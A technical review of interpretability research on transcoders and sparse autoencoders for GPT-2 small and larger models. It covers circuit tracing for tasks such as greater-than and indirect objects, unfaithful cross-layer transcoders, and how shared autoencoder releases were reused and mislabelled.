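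To trace a circuit, Dunefsky and colleagues start from one latent and calculate how much each earlier latent and attention head contributes to it. They keep the largest contributors, repeat the calculation for each, and merge the resulting paths into a graph.

### De-embeddings

Dunefsky and colleagues also take the dot product of a latent's encoder direction with the vector for each token in the vocabulary. The result, which they call a de-embedding, lists how strongly each token would directly activate the latent.

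For one latent in the layer 0 transcoder, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". The researchers concluded that it generally fires on Polish surnames. A slightly broader label might fit better, since "oglu" is typical of Turkish names and "chenko" of Ukrainian ones.

De-embeddings are most informative at layer 0, where only one attention layer has acted before the MLP. For a latent in a later layer, they leave out everything the earlier layers do with the token. Researchers can instead find the layer 0 latents most strongly connected to the later latent and read their de-embeddings.

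### How well transcoders imitate the MLPs

Dunefsky and colleagues compared transcoders with sparse autoencoders trained on MLP outputs, using GPT-2 small and two Pythia models. Each transcoder and autoencoder had 32 latents per dimension of the residual stream, or 24,576 for GPT-2 small. They replaced an MLP's output with the transcoder's prediction or the autoencoder's reconstruction and measured the model's loss on 3.2 million tokens. For a given number of active latents, the transcoders did as well as the autoencoders or better, and their advantage seemed to grow with model size. The comparison may be slightly unfair to the autoencoders, because Dunefsky and colleagues chose the learning rate using transcoders.

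In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) evaluate their own transcoders for all 12 MLPs of GPT-2 small. The transcoders explain between 73% and 94% of the variance in the MLPs' outputs, with 20 to 95 latents active on each token. The layer 11 transcoder recovers only 77% of the loss, the lowest share of any layer, but the model's loss with it in place is 3.217, only 0.035 above the lowest figure for any layer. The percentage probably looks poor because removing one MLP does limited damage.

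These tests replace one MLP at a time, but tracing a circuit through several layers relies on several transcoders at once. Two examples from Dunefsky and colleagues suggest that the errors add up. One layer 8 latent fires on semicolons in academic citations. On two versions of the same citation, its activation was about 12 in the original model, but only about 5 when transcoders replaced all the earlier MLPs. Another layer 8 latent fires on "caught". In the original model, its activation was 19.97 for "He was caught" and 0.81 for "He caught the ball". With the earlier MLPs replaced, the activations were 16.45 and 9.00, so much of a grammatical distinction that GPT-2 small makes was lost.

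The main evidence that transcoder latents are easy to interpret comes from a different model, Pythia-410M. Dunefsky and colleagues looked at the texts that most strongly activated 50 random latents from a transcoder and 50 from an autoencoder trained on the inputs to the same MLP, without knowing which latents came from which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder's latents and 38 of the autoencoder's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Of these, six of the transcoder's latents and 16 of the autoencoder's seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context.

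### Nine latents interpreted without reading the text

If researchers first read the texts that activate a latent most strongly, they may look only for connections that fit what they have seen. Dunefsky and colleagues therefore tried to work out what nine random latents in the layer 8 transcoder respond to without seeing any of the text. They could see where a latent fired, trace its circuit there and use de-embeddings. For seven of the nine, they also did not allow themselves to check which layer 0 latents were active, since this can reveal much of the text.

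One of the other two was latent 355. At one position where it fired strongly, the current token contributed through two layer 0 latents whose top de-embedding tokens were variants of a semicolon. The previous token activated a latent for years, and the one before that activated a latent connected to both Eastern European and English surnames. An opening bracket came a few tokens earlier. Dunefsky and colleagues guessed that latent 355 fires on semicolons in citations, and the texts that activated it most strongly confirmed this, with examples like "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

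The table gives all nine results, with the verdicts of Dunefsky and colleagues.

| Latent | Guess | What the top texts showed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 355 | Semicolons in academic citations | The same | Success |
| 1,447 | The word "all" | The same | Success |
| 6,569 | "Told" or "said in an interview" | The same | Success |
| 4,911 | "Though" or "although" at the start of a clause | The same | Success |
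| 6,414 | Mostly unclear, sometimes Cyrillic text | The same | Success |
| 235 | Past-tense synonyms of "catch" | Only forms of "caught" | Mostly a success |
| 2,725 | Not offering or providing things, perhaps in legal text | The same, in any kind of text | Mostly a success |
| 479 | Phrases like "with a total estimated" | A broader stretch of context | Failure |
| 9,030 | Biology as a subject of study | Scientific subjects in general | Failure |

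In both failures, the guess was too narrow. For latent 479, Dunefsky and colleagues examined three positions where it fired strongly. Their guess fit many of the latent's strongest activations but often failed on weaker ones. Attention heads played a large part in this latent's circuits, and connections through heads were generally harder to interpret.

The researchers' guesses about latents succeeded in five of nine cases, or seven if partial successes count, which is good evidence that the traced connections carry real information about a latent. But nine cases are too few to give a reliable success rate, and the researchers graded their own guesses. One of the five successes was a correct prediction that the latent would be hard to interpret.

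### Completing a range of years

A better test is a task that researchers had already studied by other means. GPT-2 small splits most years into two tokens, so after "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" it has to predict a two-digit ending, and any ending above 37 makes sense. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) gave the model 10,000 slightly longer sentences of this kind. They scored it by the total probability of endings later than the start year minus the total probability of the others. The average score was 81.7%, on a scale from −100% to 100%.

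The researchers used path patching to find the components responsible. They changed the last two digits of the start year to 01 and passed the resulting activations along a single route through the model, such as the one from MLP 10 directly to the logits, while all other routes kept their normal activations. A component that usually boosts years after 37 would then boost years after 01, including many wrong answers, so the score should fall if the route matters.

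Hanna and colleagues traced the behaviour to seven attention heads in layers 5 to 9 and the MLPs of layers 8 to 11. When only this circuit's routes carried information about the real start year, the score was 72.7%, about 89% of the original. When everything except the circuit received that year, the score fell to −36.6%.

The heads attend to the start year and copy it to the end of the sentence. MLPs 9 and 10 then raise the logits of all later years, while MLP 11 mainly raises those of the next 50 or so. MLP 8 acts mostly through the MLPs after it.

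The right set of endings changes with the start year, so no single neuron in MLP 10 can produce the whole pattern. Each neuron raises and lowers a fixed set of endings, and its activation only determines how strongly. Hanna and colleagues found that the ten most important neurons together produce a rough version of the pattern and adding more neurons makes it sharper.

This computation is less general than the name "greater-than" suggests. The circuit also operates on sentences like "The war ended in the year 1737 and started in the year 17", where the model wrongly favours later years. Given "1737 is smaller than 17", where a later number would be right, the model repeats 37. Hanna and colleagues describe the mechanism as something between memorisation and a general ability to compare numbers.

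### What transcoders added to the greater-than circuit

Dunefsky and colleagues first traced a circuit on a single sentence. Their method gave high scores to latents of MLP 10, which received information through head 9.1. They present this as agreement with the earlier study by Hanna and colleagues, whose circuit does include both components. The link from head 9.1 to MLP 10 is less well established, because in that study head 9.1 acted mainly through MLP 9 and directly on the logits, while MLP 10 depended mostly on MLPs 8 and 9.

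They then used all 100 sentences of the form "The war lasted from 17YY to 17" and selected the MLP 10 latents whose activations varied most. They looked for the layer 0 latents most strongly connected to these through head 9.1, using only the model's weights, so the connections don't depend on the test sentences. The top tokens in the layer 0 latents' de-embeddings included two-digit numbers. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, since there are only 100 such tokens in a vocabulary of more than 50,000.

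The three MLP 10 latents that varied most each respond to a particular range of start years. They promote years after that range and suppress years before it. This suggests that MLP 10 can be described simply, if approximately, as a few latents that each cover part of the century. The neurons' contributions had been harder to describe this way.

To find out how few units are enough, Dunefsky and colleagues ranked MLP 10's latents and neurons by how much their activations varied, then measured the score with all but the top ones set to zero. With fewer than 24 units, latents did better than neurons, and a handful of latents recovered most of the model's performance. But the score dropped sharply when they added the 24th latent, number 5,315, and they also plotted the results without it. Even the full transcoder did not match the original MLP.

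They suggest that latent 5,315 did harm because it raises the logits of all the years about equally. This can't be the whole explanation, because they calculated the score from the probabilities of the two-digit endings alone, and adding the same amount to all of those logits leaves the probabilities unchanged. The damage must come from the unequal part of the effect, from layer 11, or from the final normalisation, which can shrink the differences between logits when a latent adds a long vector to the residual stream.

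The comparison may also favour transcoders. A transcoder's learned offset b can hold much of the MLP's average output, and it remains when the latents are set to zero, whereas setting neurons to zero removes their average contribution. Setting the removed neurons and latents to their average values instead of zero would be a fairer test.

The transcoders are public. Neuronpedia lists them under Dunefsky and Chlenski's *Transcoders Enable Fine-Grained Interpretable Circuit Analysis for Language Models*.

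### One graph for the whole model

Ge and colleagues combined transcoders with sparse autoencoders to trace GPT-2 small from input to output. They trained a transcoder for each MLP, and sparse autoencoders on the output of each attention layer and on the residual stream before each attention layer and MLP. For a given text, the latents that fire become the nodes of a graph, and each connection between them has a weight like the dot products above.

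They call this a linear computation graph, although each node still contains a ReLU and the attention weights come from the model's own run on the text. Unlike Dunefsky and colleagues, they also examine why a head attends to a particular token, by splitting the attention score into contributions from pairs of latents, one at each of the two tokens.

The full graph is too large to read, so Ge and colleagues prune it, working backwards from the output and removing each weak latent as soon as they reach it. Suppose an early latent contributes 1.0 to the answer's logit, 0.6 through one later latent and 0.4 through another that falls below the threshold for keeping a node. Their method removes the weak later latent first, so the early latent scores 0.6. If pruning happened only after all the scores had been calculated, the early latent would keep its score of 1.0, including the 0.4 that went through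 the removed latent. On 20 indirect-object sentences, their method recovered more of the answer's logit than the usual one for graphs of the same size.

After pruning a graph, the researchers can add up the contributions of its starting nodes to see how much of the output the pruned graph explains. They consider this an advantage over ablation, which can activate backup heads. But the total measures how well the pruned graph explains the full graph, and the researchers don't test either graph against GPT-2 small. They also leave out the part of each activation that the autoencoders fail to reconstruct.

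One of the circuits tracks square brackets. A latent in the output of attention layer 1 is active inside brackets, and more strongly inside nested ones. In "[1 1 1 [2] 3]", an opening-bracket latent from layer 0 contributes 103% of the layer 1 latent's activation at "2" and 314% at "3". The contribution can exceed 100% because other latents, chiefly one for closing brackets, subtract from the total. Most of this information passes through head 1.1, which attends to brackets regardless of the current token.

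A second circuit completes the repeated word "WebM". At the second "Web", a latent that promotes capital letters gets 35% of its activation from a layer 0 latent for the earlier "M", mostly through head 5.1. That head attends to the "M" by matching a latent for "Web" with latents that mark a token as coming after "Web". This explanation, from Ge and colleagues, may be incomplete. Kissane and colleagues found that head 5.1 attends only weakly when a single token matches, and the explanation omits "in", which also matches in this text.

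Their third circuit, for indirect objects, uses largely the same heads that Wang and colleagues found, but the latents involved depend on the order of the names. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", latents mark Mary as the name after "and". The second "John" activates a latent that retrieves the "and" following the first "John", which leads the name movers to Mary. If the sentence begins "When Mary and John", the second "John" instead suppresses the latents that would retrieve the name after "and". The model retrieves Mary through a latent for people or things likely to be the main topic.

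This agrees well with Kissane and colleagues, who found that the position signal raises Mary's attention score in the first order and lowers John's in the second. The two groups trained their own autoencoders and traced the circuit in different ways, so their agreement is better evidence than either study alone. The details of Ge and colleagues' account are less certain, because the researchers used one example of each order and did not check the details by intervening on the latents. They acknowledge that circuits traced on particular inputs may not generalise.

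### Transcoder latents that match neurons

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that many transcoder latents closely match single neurons, the units transcoders were supposed to improve on. They examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, and counted a match if a latent's encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity above about 0.6 or 0.7 with the input and output directions of the same neuron.

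In most of these transcoders, matching latents made up a minority of the dictionary but around half or more of all activations in late layers. In Gemma 3 4B, for example, they were 9% of the latents two-thirds of the way through the model but accounted for 64% of the activations. Matching latents were much rarer in early layers.

The other latents seem to depend heavily on the training run. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders for one layer of Gemma 3 4B with different random seeds. When the transcoders had about 32,000 latents, 9,800 reappeared in the second run, and 7,600 of those matched neurons. When they had a million latents, only 22,000 reappeared.

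They also compared how the transcoder and the MLP respond to very small changes in their input, scoring agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect. The whole transcoder scored about 0.3. The latents that match neurons scored about the same on their own, and the remaining latents scored about 0.05.

Transcoders still had some advantages. They reconstructed the MLP's output more accurately than a small set of its most active neurons did, and they were much better at isolating specific phrases. In a test of 1,500 two-word phrases, the best latent's top text contained the phrase 75.6% of the time, compared with close to zero for neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the models themselves represent such phrases as units.

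None of these results concern GPT-2 small, whose MLPs work differently. Each neuron in the tested models multiplies two projections of its input, while a neuron in GPT-2 uses only one projection. The test would be simpler on GPT-2 small because each neuron has only one input direction to compare with a latent's encoder.

The greater-than task only hints at whether the most important latents in MLP 10 are copies of neurons. MLP 10 is late in the model, where matches between latents and neurons were common elsewhere. But if these latents were copies, keeping a few of them should have worked about as well as keeping a few neurons, and it worked better. Zeroing affects latents and neurons differently, which could explain some of that advantage. The closest parallel among the larger models is addition in Llama 3.1 8B, where the latents with strong effects were the ones that matched neurons. Removing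 their contributions cut accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

### Latents that write to several layers

In the transcoders discussed so far, each latent adds to the output of one MLP. Anthropic later introduced cross-layer transcoders, in which a latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one. A feature that persists through many layers then needs only one latent, which makes circuits smaller. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, published replications and extensions of this approach. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* applies it to the greater-than task and reports some differences from the circuit of Hanna and colleagues. These differences may partly reflect how cross-layer transcoders divide up a computation.

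*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) argues that the training objective rewards latents for skipping steps that the model performs. Once an early latent is active, letting it write to later layers as well adds little to the sparsity penalty. For example, if a latent writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the penalty is based on the length of the four vectors joined into one, which is √4, or 2. Four separate latents with the same activation would add 4 to the penalty.

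The researchers demonstrated the effect in a toy network with two MLP layers and four inputs, a, b, c and d, each either 1 or −1. The first layer computes whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d, and the second computes whether both are true. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced the outputs perfectly for all 16 possible inputs, but it used eight latents in the first layer and none in the second. The first-layer latents wrote the second layer's output directly, so the transcoder's circuit goes from the inputs to the final answer in a single step. In the network itself, the second layer computes the answer from the first layer's results, and cutting the link between the layers breaks the network. Ordinary transcoders, one for each layer, did use latents in the second layer.

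Ordinary transcoders can also learn a different mechanism from the one in the model they imitate. The Transformer Circuits Thread illustrates this with a toy network that computes the absolute value of x as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

In one of the experiments on cross-layer transcoders, researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder and a set of ordinary ones on GPT-2 small, using 100 million tokens and about 10,000 latents per layer. In the cross-layer transcoder, layer 0 often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers. In the ordinary transcoders, the numbers were similar across layers, so GPT-2 small's first layer doesn't simply need more latents. The result fits the prediction that early latents take over work from later layers. But it would also fit if many features persist from layer 0 onwards, which cross-layer transcoders are meant to capture. The researchers call this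 evidence indirect because nobody knows the model's true circuits.

One commenter on the work suggested testing the toy network on inputs other than 1 and −1, where the transcoder should give wrong answers. The commenter thought an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. Georg Lange, who proposed the research question, liked the test but thought faithfulness requires more than correct predictions. Two models could multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school, and an explanation of how one works would still be wrong about the other.

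The researchers' most direct proposed remedy is to penalise each layer's decoder vector separately, so that writing to four layers is penalised as much as using four latents. Another commenter had already tried something similar on Qwen 3 models and saw little change in how active latents were distributed across layers.

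## How later studies reused and rechecked earlier findings

Research on a single model accumulates when later studies repeat earlier results, rely on them as premises, correct them, or combine them in one explanation. The literature on GPT-2 small's autoencoders has examples of all four.

In 2026, Yin and Yu measured Bloom's reconstruction losses again and got nearly the same figures. Gupta and colleagues relied on an earlier finding that small disturbances to a real GPT-2 activation have little effect. They therefore took low sensitivity as a sign that the activation they were testing resembled those the model normally produces.

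In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) corrected Gurnee's claim that reconstruction errors do unusual damage. They moved activations increasingly far in the direction of the error and measured how much the model's output changed. With ordinary autoencoders, the output changed little at first and then steadily more, close to the effect of random displacements made to resemble real variation. With end-to-end autoencoders, the output hardly changed up to a distance of about 50 and then changed sharply. End-to-end training tolerates large errors as long as the output stays the same, but this protection seems to fail beyond a certain distance. Heimersheim also worked on the original plateau experiments and the weekday study, so these studies are not fully independent.

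*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) combined several results by deriving both feature splitting and absorption from the training objective. Suppose one latent represents base64 text and another, perpendicular to it, represents digits within base64. Reconstructing a base64 digit then takes both latents. As with red triangles, the L1 penalty is lower if the second latent points in the combined direction and reconstructs the activation alone. This doesn't make reconstruction worse, because the second latent is never needed without the first. But the base64 latent no longer fires on digits, which is absorption. If the same happens with letters and the other characters, the base64 latent no longer fires at all, and the result is feature splitting.

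Dorrell proves that in an optimal dictionary, no latent is active only when another latent is active, so feature splitting is not evidence that GPT-2 small lacks broad features. The proof concerns ideal dictionaries with an L1 penalty, so it applies less directly to TopK autoencoders. Real autoencoders met Dorrell's conditions on their training data but increasingly failed to meet them on data less similar to it.

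### Twenty studies of the public autoencoders

The table lists 20 studies that ran experiments or calculations on at least one public autoencoder for GPT-2 small. They were hand-picked to cover different kinds of evidence, and studies that only trained their own autoencoders are left out. The only study not mentioned earlier in this report is *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026), which examined all twelve of Bloom's dictionaries along with dictionaries for Gemma, Llama and DeepSeek models. Studies marked "None known" in the last column may still have follow-ups.

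| Study | Year | Autoencoders | Layers | Subject | Other work that checked or used it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gurnee | 2024 | Bloom | All | Effect of reconstruction errors | Corrected by Lee and Heimersheim |
| Bloom and Lin | 2024 | Bloom | 8 | Tokens that latents promote | Liu and Deng extended the method to other models |
| Chughtai and Lau | 2024 | Bloom | 0 | Latents for position | None known |
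| Engels and colleagues | 2024 | Bloom | 7 | Circles of days, months and years | Gupta and colleagues retested the weekday circle on larger models |
| Kissane and colleagues | 2024 | Attention-output, Bloom | All | Roles of heads, circuits | Ge and colleagues traced a similar circuit separately |
| Chaudhary and Geiger | 2024 | Bloom, OpenAI, end-to-end | 1 and 5 in detail | Facts about cities | SAEBench includes the same kind of test |
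| Giglemiani and colleagues | 2024 | Bloom | 1 | Artificial activations | None known |
| Bussmann and colleagues | 2024 | Size series | 8 | Decomposing latents | Levinson built meta-SAEs into training |
| Ayonrinde and colleagues | 2024 | Bloom | 8 | Description length | None known |
| Leask and colleagues | 2025 | Size series | 8 | Effect of dictionary size | Choi and colleagues compared sizes in new dictionaries |
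| Moghadasi and Ghaderi | 2026 | Bloom | 8 | Latents that predict failure | None known |
| Bal | 2026 | Bloom | 8 | Matching latents to concepts | None known |
| Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues | 2026 | Bloom | 6 | Grouping latents by context | None known |
| Yin and Yu | 2026 | Bloom, OpenAI | All | Improving trained autoencoders | None known |
| Dalili and Mahdavi | 2026 | Bloom | 7 | Redundancy among latents | None known |
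| *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* | 2026 | Bloom | All | Effect of single-token latents | None known |
| Xie and Al-Moubayed | 2026 | OpenAI | 7 | Attribution scores | None known |
| Ma and colleagues | 2026 | Bloom | 4, 6, 8, 10 | Whether effects add up | None known |
| Zhang and Wang | 2026 | OpenAI | All | Quality of labels, redundancy | None known |
| Noroozi and colleagues | 2026 | Bloom, OpenAI | 7 and 8 | Classification with latents | None known |

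Seven of the ten studies from 2024 and 2025 have a known follow-up. None of the ten from 2026 does, perhaps only because they are too recent. Most of the follow-ups changed the model, the autoencoders or the question, so they are better evidence of whether an idea holds elsewhere than of whether the original measurement was right.

### Layer 8 and the same few tasks

Five of the 20 studies cover every layer. Eleven of the other 15 stay within layers 6 to 8, and six of those 11 use only layer 8. None focuses on layers 9 to 11, although some of the name mover heads that complete the indirect-object task are in layer 9.

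The preference for layer 8 comes partly from Gao and colleagues, who wanted a layer late enough to contain many features but not yet specialised for predicting the next token, and chose one three-quarters of the way through the model. Leask and colleagues chose layer 8 to match them. Moghadasi and Ghaderi chose it because the candidate names should be present by then, and because Neuronpedia documents its latents especially well.

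Researchers who train their own autoencoders often choose similar layers. Ayonrinde (2024) used layer 6 in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*. So did *From Black Box to Controller* (2026), a study of steering text towards positive or negative sentiment. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used the stream after layer 8.

The studies also concentrate on a few tasks. At least seven used indirect-object sentences and at least four used year ranges, counting studies that trained their own autoencoders. Reusing a task makes results comparable, but it limits what researchers learn about the model to a few sentence templates, and results within a template may vary more than they expect. In Moghadasi and Ghaderi's sentences about people handing over objects, the failure rate was 93% for "the keys" but ranged from 0% to 16% for seven other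 objects. Earlier work had treated such objects as interchangeable.

Later studies hardly ever reuse individual latents. Bloom and Lin, Bal, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi all used the same layer 8 dictionary, but the latents they single out do not seem to overlap. The Einstein latent from the size series appears in two works, but largely the same people wrote both.

Attention heads recur across studies much more often than individual latents. Kissane et al., Ge et al. and Adler et al. all examined head 5.1, and head 9.9 appears both in the original indirect-object circuit and in later work on it. Heads keep the same number in every study because they are part of GPT-2 small. Latent 17,491 exists only in one autoencoder, and a new training run might produce a similar latent with a different number, or none at all. Findings about heads are therefore easier to check and extend, even when a latent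 first suggested them.

### Is there a reference record?

Bloom's comparison with DNA sequencing implied that many autoencoders trained on the same model should agree. Bloom thought such agreement would make researchers more confident that they were estimating the model's real features, and would then let them demand better reconstructions.

GPT-2 small has nothing comparable to the reference genomes used in genetics, which give each gene a position that any laboratory can cite, whatever machine it used. Many people use Bloom's set, and only in that sense is it the "de-facto reference release" that Moghadasi and Ghaderi call it. The set contains one training run per layer and doesn't show which latents would appear in another run.

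Some of the autoencoders needed to recheck more findings already exist. Ge and colleagues trained autoencoders for the same 12 points in the residual stream as Bloom, with the same number of latents, L1 coefficient and learning rate. They used a billion tokens instead of 300 million, took up to 256 tokens from each text instead of 128, and rescaled every activation to the same length. Latents found in both sets would have appeared despite all these differences. Bloom's layer 8 autoencoder could also be compared with the one in the size series that has 24,576 latents. For layer 6, *From Black Box to Controller* describes a new autoencoder with Bloom's main settings. Comparing the decoder directions of two such autoencoders takes little more than one matrix multiplication, yet no one seems to have published a latent-by-latent match of these sets.

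Choi and colleagues came closest to what Bloom suggested, with 189 dictionaries for layer 9. But they report agreement mainly as averages, from which someone studying a particular latent cannot tell whether it recurs. A reference record would need an entry for each direction or small group of directions, listing the number of independent runs in which it appeared, the texts that activate it and the effects of intervening on it.

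The comparison with sequencing is also limited because GPT-2 small's true features are unknown. A laboratory can test its sequencing method on DNA whose sequence it already knows, and repeated readings of one molecule have a correct answer to converge on. A record of which latents recur across training runs would help researchers identify findings that depend on a single run, but they could not use it to confirm that the other findings are correct.

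### Labels and descriptions

Neuronpedia is the closest thing to a shared record. Anyone can add an explanation or comment to a latent's page, so the site could collect corrections, but its pages sometimes show two conflicting labels without indicating which is better.

A label with a high score can still be misleading. The newer label for latent 17,491, about cryptographic keys and key management, has an average score of 96 out of 100, according to Moghadasi and Ghaderi, but the latent also fires strongly on text in which one person hands another "the keys". They advise anyone repeating their work to read the latent's top texts instead of trusting the label. The site's list of releases can also be out of date. In late 2026 it still gave "Under Peer Review" as the creator of the attention-output autoencoders, more than two years after Kissane and colleagues had published their work under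 their own names.

Papers also misdescribe the autoencoders themselves. Zhang and Wang label OpenAI's v5 autoencoders as ReLU instead of TopK and credit them to Bloom, probably because they downloaded them from an account in Bloom's name. Chaudhary and Geiger, Yin and Yu, and Noroozi and colleagues all correctly call OpenAI's autoencoders TopK.

The mistake could affect Zhang and Wang's comparison between types of autoencoder. By their counts, OpenAI's set makes up about 45% of the autoencoders they class as ReLU. They report that a language model did 5.1 percentage points worse on the dominant latents of TopK autoencoders than on the other latents. If they had counted OpenAI's set as TopK, the gap would have been about 3.4 points. Even that figure is doubtful, because they seem to have left out the TopK step.

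Other errors are smaller. Noroozi and colleagues give the L0 of Bloom's layer 7 autoencoder as both about 62 and about 54, while Bloom measured 57. Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues misattribute Bloom's layer 6 autoencoder to an "opensae-soup collection". Moghadasi and Ghaderi say their success rate on indirect-object sentences is within the range that Wang and colleagues reported, but the earlier figure was much higher and came from an easier measure. This error matters more than the other two because it makes results that were scored differently look like a successful replication.

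### What sharing saves and what it spreads

Sharing autoencoders saves a lot of computing time. Ge and colleagues needed 20 hours on a large graphics processor to train each autoencoder, or 720 hours for the 36 they trained on attention outputs and the residual stream. Using Bloom's files, Moghadasi and Ghaderi ran their main experiment on a laptop in about 20 minutes. Shared files also make disagreements easier to resolve, because two researchers who get different losses from the same autoencoder can check their code and data for differences. Within a day of Bloom's post, a reader had found the ghost-gradient bug, and the discussion below the post also showed that the autoencoders fail on long texts.

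The drawback is that studies using the same autoencoders inherit the same flaws. In the sample above, 18 of the 20 studies used at least one autoencoder from Bloom's original set or the size series. Both were trained on short passages of web text with one fixed L1 coefficient. If two studies find the same odd latent in the same autoencoder, they confirm that the autoencoder contains it but don't provide two independent pieces of evidence about GPT-2 small.

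Researchers reuse each other's training setups as well as the autoencoders they share. *From Black Box to Controller* used Bloom's L1 coefficient, learning rate and number of tokens. Ayonrinde used the same 64-token contexts and rescaling as Gao and colleagues. Retraining with the same setup can show whether a result depended on the random seed, but not whether it depended on the setup.

*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* describes a more careful procedure for a new autoencoder. The researchers chose their settings on one portion of a web dataset, fixed them, then trained three matched pairs of autoencoders and evaluated them on a different portion. Shared releases would be more useful if they took a similar approach and included several seeds and recipes for each layer, because people could then check a finding on a second dictionary without training one.

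### The move to Gemma Scope and similar suites

Much of the newer work uses larger models. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) released more than 400 autoencoders, or more than 2,000 counting versions with different sparsity. They cover every layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B and 9B models and some layers of the 27B version. Training them took over 20% as much computation as training GPT-3, more than most academic groups have available. These autoencoders use JumpReLU, which sets a latent to zero unless it exceeds a threshold learned for that latent. Yin and Yu note that no one has released a JumpReLU autoencoder for GPT-2 small. Neuronpedia lists no new releases for the model between July 2024 and November 2026.

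Lieberum and colleagues reused several designs that researchers had tried on GPT-2 small. They trained autoencoders on the joined outputs of attention heads, as Kissane and colleagues had done, and included a set of transcoders and a series of dictionaries of different sizes. They also avoided two weaknesses of Bloom's release by rescaling activations so that one sparsity setting would work similarly across layers, and by testing the autoencoders on texts of 1,024 tokens.

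Some general findings from GPT-2 small also reappeared in Gemma 2. Variance explained was again a poor predictor of how much an autoencoder raised the model's loss. Residual-stream autoencoders raised it more than those for attention or MLP outputs, even though they missed a similar share of the variance. Lieberum and colleagues think this is because all later layers depend on the residual stream, whereas a single attention or MLP layer adds only a little to it. Meta-SAEs explained about 55% of the variance of decoder directions in both GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, but the dictionaries differed enough that the close match could be a coincidence.

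Other results varied by model. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) tested whether simple statistics can predict which latents will steer a model cleanly. The statistics helped somewhat in all four models. In GPT-2 small, the chosen latents had more stable effects and caused less collateral change. In Pythia-70M, their effects were more stable but collateral change did not improve, while in Llama 3.1 8B, only collateral change improved. Each model had its own kind of autoencoder, so the differences might come from the models or the autoencoders.

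Studies now often include GPT-2 small as one of several models. It accounts for four of the 26 layers that Ma and colleagues analysed, and for 7.5% of the roughly 3.9 million latents in the main comparison of *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*. Researchers can use newer suites to test whether splitting or additivity is common across models, but some findings about GPT-2 small have no counterpart elsewhere. For example, Gemma 2 does not add learned position vectors to its tokens, so researchers cannot use its first layer to directly test what Chughtai and Lau found about the 50 or so positional latents in GPT-2 small.
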